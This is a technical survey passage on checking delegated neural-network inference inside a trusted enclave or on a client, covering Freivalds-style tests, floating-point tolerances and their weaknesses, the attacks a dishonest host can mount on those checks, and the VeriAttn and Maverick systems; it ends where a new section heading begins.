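The same difficulty arises in verifiable computation, where a weak computer delegates work to a powerful one it does not trust. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) points out that when the weak computer checks results with a secret key, the guarantee holds only until the powerful one learns that a result was rejected. The paper proposes either keeping the verdict secret or repeating the setup after a rejection.

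In the simplest protocol in their paper, the weak computer sends two inputs in random order, the real one and a test input whose answer it already has. If the worker falsifies one of the two answers and gets a rejection, it knows that it picked the test input. If the weak computer used the same test input again, the worker could answer it correctly and falsify the other answer. A single rejection reveals the entire secret, whereas with Freivalds' test it rules out only a tiny fraction of the check vectors.

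Chung and colleagues' more advanced schemes hide the test inputs with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Some of these schemes still fail if the worker learns of rejections. In earlier work by Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, repeating the setup took at least as long as the computation itself. Chung and colleagues hand most of the setup to a worker too, which leaves the verifier much less to do and makes repeating the setup reasonable. They also describe a version that prepares new secrets while it runs and stays secure when the worker learns the verdicts, but it works only if errors are not too frequent.

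*Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) removes the problem. Its second scheme needs no separate setup and has a property called robust soundness, meaning that a worker can't get a wrong result accepted even if it learns all the earlier verdicts. But the scheme relies on fully homomorphic encryption and a new cryptographic assumption, while the proof of Freivalds' test needs no such assumption.

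An enclave can hardly hide the result of a check from the host. If it stops after a failed check, the host can detect the failure because the next layer's input never arrives. The enclave could instead send made-up inputs for the remaining layers, but the user would still have to learn that there was no answer, and her reaction might reveal the failure.

Repeating the setup is the better remedy for an enclave. After a failure, it should stop, erase s and every Ws computed from it, and draw a new s before it accepts more work. If the host has learned only the verdicts, the bound of q/|S|ᵏ suggests that a few rejections would do little harm even with the old s, but the enclave can't be sure that the host has learned nothing else. A new s makes anything the host has learned about the old one useless. It also stops any error that had been passing unnoticed. The host still gets one new attempt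 per restart, so each restart adds to the total chance of error over the life of the system.

Merbaum and colleagues measured how long it takes to compute a new check vector for Qwen3-32B on a desktop computer with a 16 GB GPU. Computing Ws afresh for every matrix took more than 7 seconds, mostly because the computer had to read 32 GB of weights from disk. Their method took about 1.5 seconds. It reads only 747 MB, but from a 256 GB encoded copy of the weights. With either method, the computer can prepare the next check vectors while it handles a request, so only short requests have to wait.

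An enclave that has dropped the weights from protected memory has to read them back from storage that the host controls. It must compare them with a hash it kept, because the host could otherwise provoke a failure and then supply different weights for the new setup. To restart faster, the enclave could prepare a few spare check vectors at the beginning, each taking 36 MB for VGG16.

Merbaum and colleagues criticize Slalom because its reusable secret leaks over repeated queries. It does leak, but with Slalom's parameters the leak from verdicts alone is too small to matter, and an enclave that stops at the first rejection leaks nothing useful to the host. Their own system also reuses its precomputed vectors between requests in most experiments, and they recommend replacing the vectors when the client detects cheating.

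Drawing new check vectors for every result, as in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, also avoids the problem, because the host cannot use what it learned from earlier verdicts. But new vectors rule out precomputation, so the check then saves work only for batches.

### Why s is reusable and a mask is not

Slalom uses each mask r only once because the host sees x + r. If the enclave used the same r for two inputs, the host could subtract one masked input from the other and learn the difference between the inputs. Slalom reuses s indefinitely because the host never sees s or anything computed from it except the verdict.

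Each new mask r requires computing another rW. To avoid this, some systems reuse a small stored set of secret vectors, combining them in a new random way for each request. Saini and colleagues show that this is insecure because all the combinations lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are stored vectors, and a host that collects enough of them can work out that space. They attacked a system that hides a model's weights this way and recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about 6 minutes. They also broke integrity checks that build their test inputs from stored vectors. Their attack does not apply to the precomputed check, because s never leaves the enclave.

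### Moving data between layers

With precomputation, the enclave does only two multiplications for each number that crosses its boundary, so moving the data becomes a large part of the work of checking.

Tramèr and Boneh's figure of over 50 MB per image for VGG16 probably counts only the outputs. The network's linear layers have 9.1 million inputs and 13.6 million outputs in total. At four bytes per number, the outputs take up 54 MB, and the inputs and outputs together take up 91 MB.

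Other methods of checking need less communication. In SafetyNets, a 2017 system, the untrusted computer sends a cryptographic proof that it ran the network correctly. But producing such proofs takes so much work that SafetyNets processed only about 13 inputs a second on a four-layer network, while Tramèr and Boneh's enclave ran the same network on its own at over 3,500 a second. Moving the data within one machine takes much less work than producing the proofs.

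The number of exchanges matters as well as the amount of data. The enclave can't send a layer's input until it has the previous layer's output, so the delays add up. Merbaum and colleagues reduce the number of exchanges by joining matrices that multiply the same input. In Qwen3-32B, this cuts the exchanges per token from 449 to 257.

The client and host can avoid almost all of these exchanges when the host is allowed to see the inputs. The host then runs the whole network, including the non-linear steps, and sends back the output of every matrix product. The client repeats the non-linear steps to get the input of each product, and checks the products as they arrive. Only these outputs have to be sent, and neither side waits for a reply between layers. Both sides must get bit-for-bit identical results for the non-linear steps, or an honest host's results would fail the check. An enclave could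 use the same arrangement with its GPU.

Qwen3-32B's outputs come to about 13.8 MB per generated token, even after Merbaum and colleagues compressed them from 4 bytes per number to about 2.9. Compression works because most of the values are small. Masked outputs look like random numbers, so they can't be compressed. Sending the compressed outputs over the experiment's 1 gigabit per second connection took 0.12 seconds, about 14 times as long as checking them. The link between an enclave and a GPU in the same machine is much faster, so the imbalance there would be smaller.

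A client with spare computing power can also reduce the traffic by computing some of the products itself. It saves the most traffic per byte of memory by taking the matrices with the fewest inputs, because they produce the most outputs for their size. A desktop computer cut the traffic to 7.1 MB per token by keeping 71 of the 256 matrices in Qwen3-32B's layers on its own GPU, using 11.1 GB of memory.

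## Checking results computed in floating point

Freivalds' test needs exact arithmetic, but most neural networks run in floating point. Even a correctly computed result then differs slightly from the enclave's own value, so the enclave must either convert the network to whole numbers or accept small differences. If it accepts differences, a host can introduce errors small enough to pass the test.

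### Why honest results fail an exact test

Rounding a number to the nearest value in a floating-point format changes it by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is the format's unit roundoff. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) lists u as 2⁻²⁴ for single precision (FP32), 2⁻¹¹ for FP16, 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16 (BF16), and 2⁻⁴ or 2⁻³ for the two common forms of FP8. One rounding can therefore change a number by up to about 0.4% in BF16, and by up to about 6% or 12.5% in FP8, depending on the form.

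The order of summation also affects the result. Above 256, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has no effect either. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. To limit this loss, GPUs usually add up low-precision products in FP32 and round only the total, as Gao, Hua and Chen note in *V-ABFT* (2026). The FP32 total still depends on the order, but much less.

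In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) repeated large matrix products on a GPU in four formats and got identical bits every time, even on a second card of the same model. An exact test would still fail, because the enclave compares (xW)s with x(Ws) instead of repeating the GPU's calculation. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic but involve different intermediate values and so different rounding errors.

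### Whole numbers or a tolerance

Slalom avoids the problem by quantizing inputs and weights, at the cost of running a slightly different model.

If the operator already serves the model in 8-bit integers, an exact test doesn't reduce accuracy any further. The GPU adds up the 8-bit products in 32-bit integers, which can't overflow with fewer than 131,072 terms. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, test matrix products computed this way modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, with a check vector made of the powers of one random number. The prime is so large that the weakness of this kind of vector hardly matters. For 16,384 columns, the probability of missing a wrong row is at most 2⁻⁴⁷ with one repetition and 2⁻¹⁴¹ with three. On an Nvidia H100, the test caught every fault they injected, and one repetition took 15% as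 long as the matrix product. The test has to run on the 32-bit totals, before the GPU scales and rounds them for the next layer, so an enclave using it would do the scaling itself.

The model can instead stay in floating point. The enclave computes the difference between the two sides of the check, called the residual, and accepts the result if the residual is no larger than a tolerance ε. The enclave then guarantees only that no layer's result was far from correct. It no longer guarantees that it will either return the correct output F(x) or stop.

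### The Gaussian variant of Freivalds' test

A check vector of 0s and 1s works badly with real numbers. If the host adds 1,000 to one entry and subtracts 1,000 from another, the errors cancel whenever the two entries of s are equal, which is half the time. Ji and colleagues instead draw each entry of s from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The enclave accepts y if

|y·s − x·(Ws)| ≤ ε.

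Take the layer whose weight matrix has rows (1, 4) and (2, −1), with the input (2, 3) and the correct output (8, 5). Suppose s is (0.6, −1.1) and ε is 0.02. Then Ws is (−3.8, 2.3), and x·(Ws) is −0.7.

- An honest GPU with a small rounding error returns (8.01, 5). The residual is 0.006, and the enclave accepts.
- The host returns (9, 4). The residual is 1.7, and the enclave rejects.
- The host returns (8.02, 5.01). The two errors nearly cancel, the residual is 0.001, and the enclave accepts.

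Let e be the error in y, and let σ be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then e·s also has a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The direction of e makes no difference, so a host that doesn't know s gains nothing by spreading its error in a clever pattern. For a batch, every row has to pass, so the row with the largest error sets the limit. The lemma that Ji and colleagues prove is

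Pr[the enclave accepts] ≤ 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where σ is the length of the largest row of errors and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For large errors the right side is about 0.8·ε/σ. With k independent check vectors, the enclave raises the bound to the power k. For a single row, leaving aside honest rounding, this gives:

| Length of the error | Accepted with one check vector | Accepted with ten |
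|---|---|---|
| ε/4 | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| ε/2 | 95% | 63% |
| ε | 68% | 2.2% |
| 2ε | 38% | 0.007% |
| 10ε | 8% | 1 in 100 billion |

In floating point, unlike in the test modulo p, the chance of detecting an error depends on its size, and a small enough error almost always passes. The test therefore has a useful soundness error only if the designer first specifies how large an error counts as wrong. With ten check vectors, the soundness error falls to Slalom's 2⁻⁴⁰ only for errors at least about 13 times as long as the tolerance.

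In Freivalds' original test, the chance that k check vectors all miss an error is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This bound does not hold when the test allows a tolerance, although Alpay and Başaran quote it for their version, which does. If the error is confined to one row and its length equals the tolerance, eight check vectors would miss it about 5% of the time, compared with the 0.4% given by 2⁻⁸.

Chen and colleagues run the Gaussian test inside an enclave to check a language model's attention.

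### Setting the tolerance

One way to set ε is to calculate how large an honest rounding error can be. For a sum of n products, the classical bound is

|error| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁w₁| + … + |xₙwₙ|),

provided that nu is less than 1. With n = 4,096, nu is about 0.00024 in FP32, but it is 16 in bfloat16, so for sums carried out entirely in bfloat16 the formula gives no bound at all. If rounding errors behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, many of them cancel, and the error grows in proportion to √n·u instead of nu. For 4,096 terms this is 64 times smaller. However, the rounding errors for a particular input are fixed, and Shi points out that the assumption fails on structured inputs such as tensors of identical values.

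The classical bound is also far too loose to use as a tolerance. *TAO* (2025), a system for settling disputes over floating-point results, found that the actual errors of individual operations in transformers were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case. Most designers therefore measure the error in honest runs and add a margin. Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest residual they saw, and Alpay and Başaran at three times. Alpay and Başaran measured a largest honest residual of about 0.02% of the output in FP16 and 0.15 to 0.18% in bfloat16 and FP8. These figures changed little with matrix size and varied by at most 26% among three GPUs with the same architecture. Heating a card from 45 to 80 °C had no effect on them.

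The designer should calibrate the enclave's tolerance on hardware she controls, or have the enclave compute the reference results itself. If the enclave calibrated on the host's accelerator, the host could return deliberately noisy results during calibration and make later checks looser.

A tolerance that suits one set of inputs may not suit another. When large positive and negative terms cancel, the rounding error can be large relative to the result. Shi found that for one normalization step, the smallest tolerance that accepted every correct run was 20 times as large for some inputs as for others. Across a wider set of GPU programs, tolerances tuned on one kind of input rejected up to 30% of correct runs on another. A tolerance can also be too loose to catch real errors. A test in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, allowed differences of 50% and missed a memory error that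 corrupted results.

A better tolerance adapts to the input. Gao and colleagues calculate one for each row from the means, maxima and minima of the two matrices. In FP32 it was 7 to 20 times the actual rounding difference, but in bfloat16 it was 48 to 158 times. Much of the difficulty in bfloat16 comes from rounding the output. Gao and colleagues note that a check on the FP32 totals, before this rounding, can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. An enclave could do this check if the GPU returned the FP32 totals and the enclave rounded them, but the GPU would then have to return twice as much data.

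The tolerance must also keep false alarms very rare. Chen and colleagues had none in 1,000 honest trials of each check, and Gao and colleagues had none in 100,000 trials of each configuration. But even zero false alarms in 100,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, an enclave that ran 10,000 checks per response would stop during about a quarter of honest responses.

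In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) addressed this by modeling the rare large residuals. He collected about 80 million honest row residuals from 20,000 bfloat16 products on a Tesla T4 GPU, fitted a standard distribution for extreme values to the largest ones, and extrapolated to find the threshold for a false-alarm rate of one in a million per product. With 10,000 checks per response, this would stop about 1% of honest responses. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and he warned against using the threshold on other hardware.

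### What checks with a tolerance miss

Recent measurements come mostly from research on hardware faults, where the technique is called algorithm-based fault tolerance. It usually uses a checksum of row or column sums, as in the Huang-Abraham scheme.

In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) tested Freivalds' algorithm with a tolerance on an Apple M5, an AMD MI300X and an Nvidia H100. He changed one entry of an FP32 product by a chosen amount and ran the test with 20 check vectors, 40 times for each amount. The test never caught errors of half the threshold or less. It caught 48 to 83% of errors at the threshold and all errors of at least 1.5 times the threshold. The pattern was the same on all three chips.

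Khosla used a checksum and flipped single bits in bfloat16 results. A bfloat16 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and seven fraction bits that hold its digits. With the threshold for one false alarm in a million products, the checksum caught the following:

| Bit flipped | Caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| One of the four upper exponent bits | 166 |
| One of the four lower exponent bits | 138 |
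| Sign bit | 156 |
| One of the four upper fraction bits | 10 |
| One of the three lower fraction bits | 0 |

Khosla had set a target of catching 90% of errors in exponent bits before collecting any data, and the checksum caught 76%. It caught none of the 600 errors in the lower fraction bits, even when two or four bits were flipped at once. He had also expected errors to become harder to find in longer sums, but sign flips were about as easy to catch with 8,192 terms as with 512. The residual from an error shrank relative to the size of the terms, but so did the rounding noise.

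Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in bfloat16. Their check caught every flip in the highest exponent bits, but missed at least 80% of flips in the lowest exponent bit, which double or halve a number. Depending on the distribution of the inputs, it caught 36 to 70% of flips in the next bit, which change a number by a factor of four. The check was less sensitive for larger matrices. For one distribution, it caught 73% of the flips that changed an entry by a factor of 16 when the matrices were small, and none when they had 4,096 rows and columns.

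Real faults can be harder to detect than injected ones. Khosla cites a test by Ma and colleagues on 15 production machines known to corrupt results. An FP32 checksum missed the corruption on 14 of them, which Ma and colleagues attributed to errors small enough to pass as rounding.

Khosla also found a bug in his own analysis that would be dangerous in an enclave. Some bit flips produced residuals that were not finite numbers, and a test written as "reject if the residual exceeds the threshold" did not reject them. Checking whether NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result, exceeds a threshold always gives false, so a host could pass this test by returning NaN. The enclave should therefore accept a result only if the residual is a finite number no larger than the tolerance.

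These checks ran on the accelerator, so their overheads are a poor guide to the overhead in an enclave. On the H100, Veit's test with ten check vectors took 185% as long as the multiplication itself for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, 8% for 4,096 and 0.5% for 32,768. The overhead fell below 1% only at 16,384 on the M5 and at 32,768 on the two server chips. In bfloat16, where the H100 multiplies large matrices much faster, the overhead at 32,768 was still 2.7%. Gao and colleagues measured an average overhead of 12% on a Huawei Ascend accelerator. An enclave would have to copy the results into protected memory and then check them on a slower processor. It can't leave the check to the GPU, because a hostile host could skip the check and report that it passed.

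### Why a fixed checksum does not stop a host

A random fault is unlikely to leave every row and column sum unchanged, but a host can choose errors that do. Napolean and colleagues describe a pattern that works at any size. The host adds the same amount to two opposite corners of a rectangle in the result and subtracts it from the other two, so every row and column sum stays the same. Giving each position a different fixed weight exposes this pattern, but a host that knows the weights can use a larger pattern. If the checker computes d weighted sums for every row and column, errors that fill a grid of d + 1 rows and d + 1 columns can cancel in all of these sums.

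A random check vector does not protect against a host that knows it, because the host can choose an error that cancels against it. Alpay and Başaran used a published check vector to change a product by 50% of its size in this way, and the residual was 0.02%, no larger than for a correctly computed result. Comparing copies from four GPUs did not help when all four contained the same error. They fixed the problem by deriving the check vector from a hash of the result, which raised the residual to 64%. They can't rely on a secret vector because anyone must be able to check their records. An enclave can keep the vector secret, which is safer when the check has a tolerance. A host that can compute the vector from the hash could privately try many slightly different wrong results until one passed.

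Keeping the same secret vector s after a rejection is much riskier in floating point than in exact arithmetic, where a rejection reveals almost nothing. With a tolerance and a single Gaussian vector, the host could add an error to one entry of y and increase it until the enclave rejected the result. The size of that error would reveal roughly how large s is in that position. After a few thousand rejections, the host would know enough about s to build large errors that cancel in the check. If the enclave stops at the first rejection and draws a new s, the table for the Gaussian test gives the odds for the host's first large error, regardless of any smaller errors before it. But with floating point, even honest results occasionally fail, so an operator may be tempted to ignore a rejection and continue.

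### Errors kept below the tolerance

A careful host would keep its errors small enough to pass the check every time. Alpay and Başaran estimate that on an H200 GPU, a host that can't see the check vector could still change a product by about 0.1% of its size in FP16 and 0.5% in FP8. This is a small change for one layer, but the host can make it in every layer.

Rounding errors from an honest host point in many directions and partly cancel, while a dishonest host can make all its errors push the output in the same direction. Suppose a network has 256 matrix products, each with an error of 0.5%, and later layers neither amplify nor shrink the errors. Errors in random directions would add up to about 8% of the output, and errors in the same direction to 128%. Real networks amplify some errors and shrink others, so these numbers are only illustrative.

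Rounding differences can change what a language model writes even when the accelerator is honest. Veit cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model the same mathematics problems under twelve configurations, differing only in the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The outputs diverged on 96.6% of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Those responses could be thousands of tokens long. In a shorter test, Chen and colleagues had four models generate 100 tokens each, and the numerical differences their check allows in honest runs never changed which token the model ranked first. A small difference matters when two tokens have nearly equal scores, and a long response has many more places where this happens. After one token changes, the rest of the response can change too.

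None of this involved an attacker, and neither did most experiments with injected errors. Chen and colleagues caught all of the errors they injected, but those errors changed entries by about 1% or more, and the researchers did not try to keep them below the tolerance.

*TAO* is the main exception. It tested attacks designed to stay within the tolerance on an image classifier, an image generator and two language models. No attack succeeded when the tolerances were based on honest runs, even when they were made three times as loose. When the tolerances were based only on theoretical bounds, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. These results support margins of two or three times the largest honest residual, like those of Chen and colleagues and of Alpay and Başaran. They are less encouraging for Gao and colleagues' bfloat16 tolerances, which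 are closer to the theoretical bounds, at 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference.

A success rate of zero applies only to the attacks that were tested, and better attacks may succeed. A host may also have an easier goal than forcing one specific answer. If it only wants to change a few close choices in a long response, such as which of two products to recommend, it can wait until the scores are nearly equal and a very small error is enough.

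## Checking attention and token-by-token generation

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying by fixed weights, and an enclave can check these products with precomputed vectors. Attention, the step in which each token uses information from the tokens before it, instead multiplies matrices that both depend on the prompt, and its share of the work grows as the text gets longer. An enclave can compute attention itself, or leave it to the accelerator and check the result by other means.

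### What attention computes

A model splits attention into parallel units called heads. For each token, a head multiplies the token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, each usually with d = 64 or 128 entries. It then scores the token's query against the key of every token so far by taking the dot product q·k and dividing it by √d. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

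For example, suppose the query is (1, 2) and two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (4, 1) and (2, 3). Without the division by √d, the scores are 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 10.11, so the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the output is (2.54, 2.46).

The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache and computes only the new token's key and value.

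### Why the precomputed check fails

Let the rows of Q and K be the queries and keys of all the tokens. The scores are the product QKᵀ, where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. To check this product with Freivalds' test, the enclave needs Kᵀs, where s is a random vector, and it can't compute Kᵀs before the prompt arrives. During prefill, the test still saves work without precomputation because the queries form a batch. During decoding, it saves none because there is only one query, and computing Kᵀs takes as many multiplications as computing the scores.

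*Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls products of two changing matrices "multiplicative" and products with one fixed matrix "additive". Its method also sends softmax's exponentials to the GPU and checks them separately, because Freivalds' test can't verify them.

An enclave that followed Slalom would instead fetch the scores from the GPU, compute softmax and send the weights back. With 4,096 tokens, each head has 16.8 million scores. Chen and colleagues measured the attention step alone and found this method slower than not using the GPU.

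### How VeriAttn checks the exponentials

Chen and colleagues' system, VeriAttn, leaves both matrix products and the exponentials to the GPU. For a prompt, it works as follows:

1. The enclave sends the GPU the matrices Q, K and V, which come from ordinary linear layers that it has already checked.
2. The GPU computes the scores and their exponentials, E, and returns E.
3. The GPU computes U = EV and returns U, without waiting for the enclave.
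4. The enclave checks E against Q and K, and adds up each row of E.
5. The enclave checks U against E and V, and divides each row of U by the matching row sum to get the output.

The GPU never returns the scores, because the enclave can check the exponentials without them. Logarithms turn exponentials back into scores, and the scores are linear in the keys. The enclave gives each position i a secret whole-number coefficient aᵢ between 1 and N. If the GPU returns y₁, …, y_L for a query q, the enclave checks that

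log(y₁^a₁ · y₂^a₂ · … · y_L^a_L) = q·(a₁k₁ + … + a_Lk_L)/√d,

up to a tolerance. It needs one logarithm per row, and no exponentials.

In the example, suppose the secret coefficients are 3 and 2. The weighted sum of the keys is (3, 2), and its dot product with the query is 7. The GPU's exponentials give 2.72³ · 7.39², which is about e⁷, so the logarithm is also 7. If the GPU swapped the two exponentials, the logarithm would be 3·2 + 2·1 = 8, and the enclave would reject them.

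A product of thousands of exponentials can be too large or too small for a floating-point number, so the enclave stores its scale separately. It also rejects any returned value that is zero, negative, infinite or NaN.

### The soundness error of this check

Let Δᵢ be the error in the logarithm of yᵢ. In exact arithmetic, a wrong row passes only if a₁Δ₁ + … + a_LΔ_L = 0. A row with one wrong entry always fails, because that entry's coefficient is not zero. A row with several wrong entries passes with probability at most 1/N, by the same argument as for Freivalds' test.

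In floating point, the sum only has to come within the tolerance ε of zero. The 1/N bound still holds if the largest Δ is more than 2ε, but smaller errors are more likely to pass the check. Increasing N doesn't remove this weakness, because the coefficients also multiply ordinary rounding errors, so ε has to grow with N.

Chen and colleagues also multiply the difference between the two sides by a random number from a normal distribution before comparing it with the tolerance. With g such numbers for each of c sets of coefficients, they bound the probability that a row with several wrong entries passes by

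(1/N + (2Φ(ε/σ) − 1)ᵍ)ᶜ,

where σ is the smallest difference that counts as wrong. They don't give values for N or σ, so the formula does not yield a numerical soundness error. The random multiplier also seems to make the check weaker. A difference 50 times the tolerance would pass whenever the multiplier was between −0.02 and 0.02, which happens 1.6% of the time. Repetition makes this unlikely, but comparing the difference directly with the tolerance would catch it every time.

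The proof assumes new coefficients for each row, but the check saves computation only by reusing them. If every row had its own coefficients, the enclave would have to compute a new weighted sum of the keys for each row, which takes as many multiplications as computing the scores. Reuse is probably safe if the coefficients stay secret and the enclave replaces them after the first rejection, as with a reusable check vector.

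### How VeriAttn checks the weighted sum of values

The enclave checks U = EV with the Gaussian variant of Freivalds' test. It draws a secret vector w with d entries, computes Vw, and checks that E(Vw) and Uw agree within a tolerance.

In the example, U is 2.72·(4, 1) + 7.39·(2, 3) = (25.65, 24.89). If w is (0.6, −1.1), the dot products of the values (4, 1) and (2, 3) with w are 1.3 and −2.1. Multiplying these by the exponentials 2.72 and 7.39 and adding the results gives −11.98, which equals U·w.

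This check also works for a single query, because Vw contains one number per token. When the model generates a token, the enclave computes v·w for the new value and appends it to the stored list, so it never has to reprocess the older values. The enclave could do something similar for the keys by keeping a running total of aᵢkᵢ, although Chen and colleagues assume that it adds up all the keys at every step when they estimate the computation needed for decoding.

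### Prompts and generated tokens

During prefill, the main difficulty is the size of E. VeriAttn divides the heads into blocks and the rows of E into tiles, so the enclave can check one tile while the GPU computes another and a third is being transferred. Long prompts ran fastest with 8 blocks of heads and 32 tiles.

During decoding, E has only one row per head, but every new token needs the whole KV cache. The enclave keeps a complete copy in protected memory, and the GPU keeps as much as it has room for. For the rest, the enclave sends some of the keys and values to the GPU at each step and computes attention over the others itself. Each side produces a sum of values and a sum of exponentials, and the enclave combines them:

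output = (U_GPU + U_enclave) / (Z_GPU + Z_enclave),

where Z is the sum of the exponentials.

With no cache on the GPU, sending 40 to 60% of the keys and values was usually fastest, at up to 1.7 times the speed of sending everything. VeriAttn adjusts this share while it runs, depending on which side is waiting.

### Measured speed and false alarms

Chen and colleagues ran VeriAttn in an Intel TDX virtual machine with 16 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory, attached to an Nvidia H20 GPU. They tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two models with 14 billion, Qwen3 and Phi-4. Across these models, VeriAttn was faster than the alternatives by these factors:

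| | Compared with Slalom's arrangement | Compared with running everything in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60 to 3.38 | 3.14 to 5.19 |
| Average time per token, 10,000 generated tokens | 3.86 to 5.42 | 2.21 to 3.15 |

zkLLM, which produces cryptographic proofs of inference, was about a hundred times slower than VeriAttn. There was no comparison with a GPU running without checks, so the results don't give the price of verification.

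The decoding results also depend on an artificial limit of 2,000 tokens in the GPU's cache. The GPU had 96 GB of memory, and Llama 3 8B needs about 131 KB per token in 16-bit precision, so a cache of 10,000 tokens would take up only 1.3 GB. The limit simulates a server whose memory is full of other users' requests. With a single user, Slalom's arrangement would not have to keep moving the cache and would probably do better.

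Both checks caught every injected error on Qwen3-14B and raised no false alarms. However, the errors were easy to detect in small exponentials because they changed any entry below 1 by a fixed 0.01. An exponential of 0.02 changed by half, and one below 0.01 could become negative, which the enclave rejects. The 1,000 honest trials of each check are also few compared with the 4,000 attention steps in a 100-token answer from this 40-layer model.

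### The cost for one attention head

Consider one head with d = 128 and a prompt of 4,096 tokens, using 16-bit numbers. For simplicity, let every token attend to every other. (In practice a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which roughly halves the work.)

To compute the scores itself, the enclave would need 4,096 × 4,096 × 128 = 2.1 billion multiplications. It would need another 2.1 billion to multiply E by V, and would also have to compute 16.8 million exponentials. Checking U with ten secret vectors takes 178 million multiplications. If the enclave checks E with ten sets of coefficients between 1 and 16, raising each exponential to its powers and multiplying the results takes about 25 multiplications per entry, or 420 million in total. Ten sets would reduce the chance of exact cancellation to 2⁻⁴⁰.

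The times below are scaled down from Chen and colleagues' measurements for 6,000 tokens, assuming those measurements cover the 40 heads of one layer. The transfer times use their measured speeds of 32 GB/s for copying data out of protected memory and 15 GB/s for the link to the GPU.

| Task | Data moved | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing attention in the enclave | none | 32 ms |
| Computing attention on the GPU, at full speed | none | 0.06 ms |
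| Moving Q, K, V, E and U for VeriAttn | 37.7 MB | 3.7 ms |
| Checking E and U in the enclave | none | 1.8 ms |
| Moving data in Slalom's arrangement | 71.3 MB | 7.0 ms |

Moving the data takes twice as long as checking it, and E accounts for 33.6 MB of the 37.7 MB. VeriAttn can hide some of this time by working on several tiles at once, but it can't avoid sending E, because the enclave has to read every exponential. The estimated speedup over the enclave alone is almost six times, but the measured speedup for the attention step was only 3.0 to 3.5 times at 6,000 tokens, so there must be other overheads.

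For one new token after 4,096 others, attention takes about a million multiplications, and the keys and values take up 2.1 MB. Sending them over the link takes 0.14 ms, while the enclave could read them from its own memory in about 0.004 ms at 500 GB/s, so it makes sense for the enclave to compute part of the attention itself when the GPU doesn't already hold the cache.

### Maverick

The trusted side can avoid checking attention by computing all of it itself. *Talaria*, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), keeps the KV cache inside a protected virtual machine and sends the GPU only masked multiplications by weight matrices. Merbaum and colleagues divide the work the same way in Maverick, but their trusted side is the user's own laptop or desktop, which checks a remote server's work. Maverick therefore needs no enclave, although an enclave could replace the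 user's machine.

Decoding multiplies one vector at a time by each weight matrix W, so the client needs Ws in advance. Maverick makes new check vectors cheap with an error-correcting code:

1. Before any requests, someone computes WG, where G is the public matrix of the code and has more columns than W. This involves no secrets, so one party can do it for every user, and anyone can verify it.
2. The client picks 31 columns of G at random and adds them up with random nonzero coefficients to get s.
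3. It adds up the same columns of WG, with the same coefficients, to get Ws.
4. It accepts the server's y if y·s = x·(Ws), modulo a prime of about 2 billion.

The code turns an error in even one entry of y into errors in at least half the positions of a longer vector. The 31 random columns all miss these positions with probability at most 2⁻³¹. If at least one column hits, the random coefficients make the errors cancel with a probability of about one in 2 billion. Together, this gives a soundness error of about one in a billion, and a second repetition reduces it to about one in 10¹⁸. (The code is itself random, and there is a small extra chance that it spreads errors less well than intended.)

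On one processor thread, checking a product with a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix took 4 milliseconds, and computing it took 135. With a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, checking took as long as computing. For a prompt, the client combines the products for all the tokens using secret random coefficients and checks the combination once per matrix.

The code doesn't help with attention, because encoding the keys and values would take more work than computing attention with them directly. The client therefore computes attention from its own copy of the cache. For Qwen3-32B with 4,096 tokens of context, this takes about 4.3 billion multiplications per token, roughly an eighth as many as the weight matrices require. On the laptop, attention became the bottleneck for prompts of about 2,048 tokens or more.

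Even so, the laptop generated about 8 tokens a second with Qwen3-32B, and the desktop generated 18. When the laptop ran the model locally, it needed almost an hour to generate 128 tokens. With Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and fits on neither machine, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens a second and the desktop 24 to 33. Maverick's whole-number arithmetic changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2%.

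In these tests the server could read the prompt and the answer. Maverick can also hide both with masks. The client builds the masks from a few columns of a second public matrix, which lets it remove their effect without computing rW. Their secrecy depends on a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise. The server knows the weights with or without masks. Masking requires an exchange between client and server for every product, so it suits machines in the same data center, such as a trusted GPU that delegates work to an untrusted one. On Qwen2.5-72B, such a pair generated 18 to 22 tokens a second, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

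### Corrupted and stale keys and values

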